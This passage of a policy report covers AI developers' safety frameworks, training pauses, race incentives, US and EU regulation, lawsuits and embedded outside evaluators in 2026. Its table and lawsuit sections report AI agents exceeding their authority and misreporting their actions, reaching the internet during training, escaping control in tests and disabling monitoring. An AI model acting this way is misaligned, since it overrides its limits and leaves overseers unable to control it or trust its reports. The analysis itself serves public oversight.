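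Investors did not seem alarmed by the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, though many other things can affect one morning's price.

### How much did development slow?

Companies kept releasing models throughout these months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the same month it designated the model Critical. Google went ahead with its Gemini 4 models but at first withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the general public. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Claude Mythos 5.2 by 9 November, before it announced its hold on general releases.

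The known pauses were also short compared with the acceleration they were meant to manage. OpenAI's two training pauses add up to 25 days at most. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models roughly twice as fast as before. At that rate, a company that stopped all work for six weeks would still make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it used to make in 92. Anthropic did not stop all work, so it probably lost less than six weeks of progress.

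This calculation leaves out delays from stricter isolation and monitoring, which can slow research every day after a pause ends. OpenAI's complaints about cost suggest that this happened. But a two-week training pause may delay a release by less than two weeks if staff use the time for work they would otherwise have done later.

### Did the frameworks cause the delays?

| Decision | What prompted it | Required by the framework? | How long it lasted | What continued |
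|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some work on Astra | Tests could not rule out Critical cyber ability | Yes, by most accounts, though the text describes a full halt | From 7 August; much of the work was still waiting on 18 August | Work that met the stricter controls |
| OpenAI restricts Astra's release | Critical designation | It required adequate safeguards; OpenAI chose their form | No fixed end | Release without the most advanced cyber abilities |
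| OpenAI's first training pause | Hugging Face incident, and possibly the Astra findings | No specific threshold | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | Smaller runs, other research, products |
| OpenAI's second training pause | An agent in training reached the internet | No; an assumption in a safety case had failed | 11 days by OpenAI's count, until 1 October | Work on less capable models |
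| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its authority and misreported its actions | Not clearly | Permanent for this version | Use of the base model for later versions |
| Anthropic pauses some training environments | Its own test incidents | No known requirement | Several weeks | Lower-risk training |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | Executives' decision, with no incident behind it | Not clearly | At least six weeks, until January 2027 | Security and monitoring work |
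| Anthropic holds back general releases and one full internal deployment | Executives' decision | No known requirement | No end date reported | Models already released |

One reading of these events is that the frameworks worked. OpenAI had described a dangerous level of hacking ability long before it had a model at that level, so its testers knew what to look for. When tests suggested that Astra might have reached that level, the company slowed down, even though Astra had harmed nobody. Critics such as Calvin and Johnston could press OpenAI on the Critical level only because the company had published it.

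The other reading is that incidents and executives' discretion drove most of the decisions, and the documents followed. This explains more of the table. OpenAI announced the Astra slowdown 17 days after it admitted its part in the Hugging Face incident, when experts were publicly asking whether it would keep its promise to halt. Nobody can know what it would have done without the incident, but in February, before any major incident, it had decided that the safeguard requirement GPT-5.3-Codex seemed to trigger did not apply. The company extended its monitoring to all tool-using tests of its stronger models only after July, and took its frontier training offline only after September.

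Anthropic's six-week delay fits the first reading even less well, because its leaders chose to wait when their policy would probably have let them continue. Companies can therefore be more cautious than their rules require. But when these decisions are left to leaders' discretion, outsiders have little idea when a company will start or end a pause. OpenAI, for example, still plans to build new models on the base of GPT-6.1 Astra, but it has not published the score they would need to meet the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet.

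## Who can enforce the commitments?

State attorneys general and the European Commission can enforce parts of the companies' safety commitments, and investors may be able to sue if a company lies about them. The Commission can also order a dangerous model off the European market. In the United States, stopping a company from training a model would probably take a court order, and nobody has won one yet. It is still mainly up to the companies whether they keep their promises to halt or delay development, which matter most for superintelligence.

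### Why a voluntary framework binds weakly

A company with a voluntary framework writes the rules, judges whether it has followed them, and can change them. OpenAI judged its own compliance when it decided that one of its requirements did not apply to GPT-5.3-Codex. Outsiders who disagree with such a decision usually can't take the company to court. A contract requires each side to give something in return for the other's promise, and the public gives OpenAI nothing in return for its framework.

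Laws against deceiving consumers and investors partly fill this gap. But they mostly punish misleading statements, so a company that behaves dangerously and is honest about it may not break them. Reputation also helps when people notice a broken public promise, since the company may lose staff and customers.

### Why competitors race

Suppose Larkfield has one rival. Each company can wait until its safeguards are ready or race. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each company.

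| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Larkfield holds back** | Larkfield 3, rival 3 | Larkfield 0, rival 4 |
| **Larkfield races** | Larkfield 4, rival 0 | Larkfield 1, rival 1 |

If the rival holds back, Larkfield gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, Larkfield gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for Larkfield in both cases, and the same is true for the rival. So both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising each other to hold back doesn't change these payoffs, so each company still gains by breaking its promise.

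Now suppose a law takes 2 points from any company that races.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Larkfield holds back** | Larkfield 3, rival 3 | Larkfield 0, rival 2 |
| **Larkfield races** | Larkfield 2, rival 0 | Larkfield −1, rival −1 |

Larkfield and its rival now each do better by holding back, whatever the other does, so neither ever pays the penalty. Both are also better off than they were without the law, which gives them a selfish reason to ask for it.

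The example resembles Anthropic's argument for dropping its general promise to pause, but real companies don't always behave like the ones in the example. Anthropic later delayed its next model without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Its leaders may care about things the table leaves out, or the delay may have done them little harm.

Companies also face the same choice many times. Larkfield gains one point now by racing, but if its rival responds by racing in every later round, Larkfield loses two points in each. This threat can keep both companies careful if each can see what the other is doing. It fails if they believe that the first company to build self-improving AI will win for good, because they then expect no later rounds.

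American companies also can't agree among themselves to slow down without risking antitrust suits. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have already filed such suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A legal penalty avoids this problem because it doesn't require the companies to coordinate.

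### Uncertain detection and rivals abroad

A company gains one point by racing in either column of the first table. The expected penalty (the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection) must therefore be more than one point to deter racing. A penalty of 2 works only if inspectors catch more than half of the companies that race. If they catch one in four, the expected penalty is 0.5, and both companies will go back to racing. The government would then need a penalty above 4, or better inspectors.

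Automated AI research is hard to detect because a company can do it without releasing anything. Anthropic has admitted that it was late to recognise an acceleration in its own research, and an outside inspector would probably do no better without access to the company's data.

If the rival is abroad and the law applies only to Larkfield, Larkfield holds back and gets 0, while the rival races and gets 4. Without the law, Larkfield would get 1. President Trump's argument that strict rules would help China follows the same logic. But these numbers cover only what the companies gain, and the public may be safer with one company racing than with two. A government can also make racing less attractive abroad by restricting chip exports, by agreeing with the other government on the same penalty, or by requiring foreign companies to follow its rules if they want to sell to its citizens.

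### Laws on safety frameworks

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has required safety frameworks since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework, follow it, and regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act is similar, and the European Union's AI Act goes further.

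| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Main duty | Publish a framework, follow it, and report on new frontier models | Much the same | Assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect models from theft |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice, depending on the harm |
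| Who checks | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports; the attorney general can sue | An office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general can sue | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Known penalties for frontier developers | None | Not yet in force | None |

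The penalties differ enormously. If Larkfield had $20 billion in annual revenue, California's largest penalty for one violation would equal about 26 minutes of revenue, and the EU's would equal 11 days. California's fine would hardly change the numbers in the race example. A finding that Larkfield had broken the law might hurt it more than the fine, especially if it sells to governments or banks.

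Illinois's SB 315 requires safety audits from 2028, which California and New York do not. How much the audits achieve will depend largely on whether auditors check only that a company followed its own plan or also judge whether the plan was good enough. Crowell & Moring reports that California passed laws in October 2026 creating a process to validate auditors.

Congress could replace these state laws. It is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would require risk management and independent evaluation. The White House wants federal law to override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to a machine-written summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). If Congress agreed, companies' duties under state law could end before the first Illinois audit.

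### How the European rules work

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Its strictest rules for these models cover those with "systemic risk", which by default means any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A voluntary Code of Practice describes in more detail how to comply. Companies that don't sign it, such as Meta, which refused in 2025, must still show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements.

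The AI Office can demand documents and run its own tests on a model. The Commission can order a company to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This gives Europe something close to the certain penalty in the race example, at least for models on sale there. A company can avoid much of this enforcement by not offering its best model in Europe, and could still use that model elsewhere to build its successor.

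OpenAI has made its Irish subsidiary responsible for complying with the Code, and the subsidiary's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. OpenAI has promised to draw up a plan to fix the problem if it finds that it has not followed its framework. It also decides every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. These duties are more specific than anything in the Seoul commitments. But OpenAI still assesses its own compliance first, and the AI Office needs enough skilled staff to notice if that assessment is wrong.

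### Do these laws reward vague promises?

A law can require a company to publish and follow its own framework, or it can set a standard that every company must meet. California's law is almost entirely of the first kind. It lists subjects that a framework must cover, such as thresholds, safeguards and the security of model weights, but lets the company decide how strict to be.

Enforcement gives companies a reason to write vague commitments. It is much easier for an attorney general to prove that Larkfield exceeded a numerical limit on successful attacks than to prove that its safeguards were not "robust". Larkfield's lawyers would therefore have good reason to remove such a limit, even if its engineers wanted to keep it.

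The companies' behaviour fits this prediction but doesn't prove it. xAI dropped its numerical limits six months after California's law took effect. OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote a separate framework for legal purposes, and OpenAI's omits its promise to halt development at the Critical level. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to that document and decides which updates it needs. But companies also removed numbers before the law existed, and a separate legal document may simply be easier for regulators to use.

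California's law offers some protection against empty promises. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, so it can't weaken the text in secret. The ban on false statements also applies to claims a company makes outside the framework. These rules make it harder to present a weak framework as strict, but they don't require a company to strengthen one.

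The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The final version dropped the ban and followed California's approach more closely. The EU's Act sets a standard by requiring companies to reduce systemic risks, but the Code lets each company propose the level of risk it considers acceptable. The AI Office can then challenge that level.

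If regulators set the standard themselves, they could choose a bad test, or one that is out of date within a year, and companies might then train their models to pass it. As a compromise, regulators could let companies choose their own thresholds but require them to state each one precisely enough for an auditor to check. This would remove the legal advantage of vague wording without requiring regulators to know the right threshold, but a company could still choose one that is far too lenient.

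### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 has no legal force. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

- **Internal controls** monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
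- **An internal team** checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
- **An independent external auditor or evaluator** also assesses whether they work.
- **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they find.

These are sensible layers, and the first covers training, which many earlier commitments neglected. But the Accord sets no threshold for stopping, and the reports go to the company's own board; the company doesn't have to send them to the government. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The companies accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

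The Accord has had some effect. OpenAI cited it when announcing its outside assessors in November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It may also have indirect legal consequences. The Accord itself creates no legal duty to have an independent auditor, but a company that falsely claims in public to have one could be sued for deception.

On 4 October Trump also set up a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that coordinates federal policy but has no power of its own to enforce the Accord. Its report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due within 120 days, around the beginning of February 2027.

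### The FTC and the state attorneys general

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that mislead the public. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. It does not appear to have brought a case yet. Even if it wins one, it usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. Instead, it gets an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps to lead the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created partly to keep America ahead in AI. That role could make the FTC less willing to ask for anything that would slow the leading companies.

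On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. He accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to rights that the public shares. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)).

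OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI company has found. It pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The complaint uses some of those disclosures against OpenAI, including its report that agents had disabled monitoring, which could lead companies to publish less. But if the figures of 80 and 27 are right, the law also needs to punish companies for disclosing too little.

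The state is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. It could be much higher, because California courts have sometimes counted each misleading communication separately. Bonta is also asking for a court order that would make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. The requirement to change its practices would matter most for safety, because OpenAI could not rewrite it or decide for itself whether it had complied.

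California has a financial reason to be lenient with the industry. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state attracted $366 billion in industry-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The attorney general sued anyway, which suggests that the state's threat of enforcement is real.

Other states want to restrict development itself. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight more states sued in October over harm to ChatGPT users and want a court to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reported in November that Florida's request was still pending.

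### Can a lawsuit stop development?

On 12 November, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to stop them from developing more advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, relies largely on the companies' own statements. It quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly", and claims that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems.

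Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the nonprofits' complaint treats five practices as unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of AGI or superintelligence. No court had ruled on these claims when the article appeared, a day after the complaint.

Unlike a state attorney general, the plaintiffs are private parties, who can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property because of the practice they complain about. In 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to fight the practice, so the non-profits may meet it. They would then have to persuade a judge that a law about business conduct allows a court to stop research that no legislature has banned. A judge might well leave that decision to lawmakers.

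A court seems more likely to issue a narrow order than a general freeze. It could tell a company to isolate its tests properly or to stop making a particular claim about safety, and then check whether the company had obeyed. Judges are used to this kind of order. A general freeze would require the court to define superintelligence and decide when a company was close to it, which the companies themselves have not managed to do.

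### What investors can do

Anthropic's stock-market listing gives investors a right to sue that the general public does not have. If the document offering the shares contained a materially false statement, buyers can generally recover their losses without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For later statements, they normally have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, can also act. Anthropic therefore takes a legal risk if it claims to have a safeguard it lacks.

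Securities law mainly requires companies to be honest about danger, though, and a company can comply by publishing a frightening warning. The non-profits' complaint quotes Anthropic's warning, added to its registration statement in November, that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the entire insurance industry might be able to cover. The warning protects Anthropic from shareholders who might later claim they didn't know about the risk, but it doesn't make such an incident less likely.

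The same warning shows why lawsuits after a disaster would not be enough. The threat of damages makes a company careful only up to the amount it can pay. If Larkfield is worth $100 billion and takes a risk that could cause $10 trillion in harm, its owners can lose at most 1% of what the public could lose. Requiring insurance would normally make the company pay for the risk in advance, but that won't work if no insurer can cover the loss.

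OpenAI's main business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty. In a listed company, they need shares worth $2 million or 2% of the total, whichever is less. A pension fund could easily meet that threshold. But judges give directors a lot of freedom in how they balance the two, and shareholders who sue to make a company slow down may reduce the value of their own shares if they win.

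### The Trust and the safety committee

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has more power over the company's directors than over its safety decisions. It can elect directors who could replace the chief executive. This power is strong but slow, so it would be hard to use in the few days before a release. Shareholders can also limit the Trust. When Anthropic described it in 2023, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change its terms without the trustees' consent.

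OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more direct power because it can require safeguards and halt the release of a model. OpenAI agreed to this in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed it to restructure. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. OpenAI must also present material changes to its legal framework to the committee, though the framework's text provides for "oversight" rather than approval.

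Because OpenAI made this agreement with two states, it can't drop the committee's power as easily as it can edit a framework. But the committee decides whether to use that power, and OpenAI did not credit the committee with any of the pauses in 2026. A power to halt releases also wouldn't cover automated research inside the company.

### What METR can see and publish at Anthropic

Directors, courts and regulators need to know what is happening inside a company, and embedded evaluators could tell them. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team nearly the same access as an employee. Earlier reviews relied much more on trust. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic chose which material to share, and METR had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were given in good faith.

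Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks (UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*).

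Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can remove certain narrow kinds of information. METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, without revealing what Anthropic removed. This arrangement is better than an ordinary consulting contract, but it is limited, as the heavy redactions in METR's report on research acceleration show.

Anthropic plans three tiers of access for different evaluators.

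| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First, including SecureBio | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact |
| Third, so far only METR | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. It needs Anthropic's permission to publish, so the public may never hear about an unwelcome finding. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review.

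Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators place inside large banks. But bank inspectors work for an authority that can punish the bank, and METR has no such authority behind it. There are also fewer evaluators than bank inspectors. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" because they would spend most of their time keeping up with documents. He is probably right about a full audit, but six people can still investigate a few important questions well, as METR did when it estimated the pace of Anthropic's research.

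### OpenAI's narrower version

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic and give evaluators "employee-like access". The agreements OpenAI signed in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce give them much less access.

| Assessor | What it examines | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; only agreed models and periods |
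| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |

None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that such conversations matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to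 more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. The right is useful because a public statement that OpenAI refused to confirm a finding would itself be a warning.

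thezvi welcomes the four projects but concludes that they don't fulfil Altman's promise. He also quotes Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. Balesni says that in his last week there he saw outside auditors bargaining for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment. He got no good answer. By thezvi's account, OpenAI had fired the three over how they shared information with outside safety partners. Whatever the merits of those decisions, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

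Companies have legitimate reasons to limit evaluators' access. METR disclosed in August that it had two notable security incidents earlier in the year, including the theft of a key for using public AI models. An evaluator that can see everything is also a target for anyone who wants to steal that information. But this risk is a better reason to provide company laptops and secure offices, as Anthropic does, than to restrict which employees an evaluator may talk to.

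### Who pays, and can evaluators stop anything?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the standard that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR, which takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, seems to meet this standard. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, is harder to call independent because it has a commercial partnership with the company. Goodfire's position at OpenAI is similar. According to thezvi, OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire's project looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* does include rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods.

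Both companies also choose their own evaluators. Even an evaluator that takes no money may feel pressure to please the company so that it is invited back, and some of OpenAI's projects last only weeks. A regulator could remove this pressure by choosing the evaluators itself and paying them from a fee on all the leading developers.

No evaluator at either company has the power to stop a training run or a release, but evaluators can make it more likely that somebody notices a broken promise. In the race example, if an evaluator raised the chance of detection from one in four to three in four, the expected penalty would rise from 0.5 to 1.5 and holding back would become the better choice. This works only if there is a penalty. If METR found that Anthropic had ignored its own policy, it could publish the finding, and California's attorney general could then investigate and sue for up to $1 million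 per violation. In the meantime, the training could continue unless Anthropic stopped it or a judge ordered the company to.
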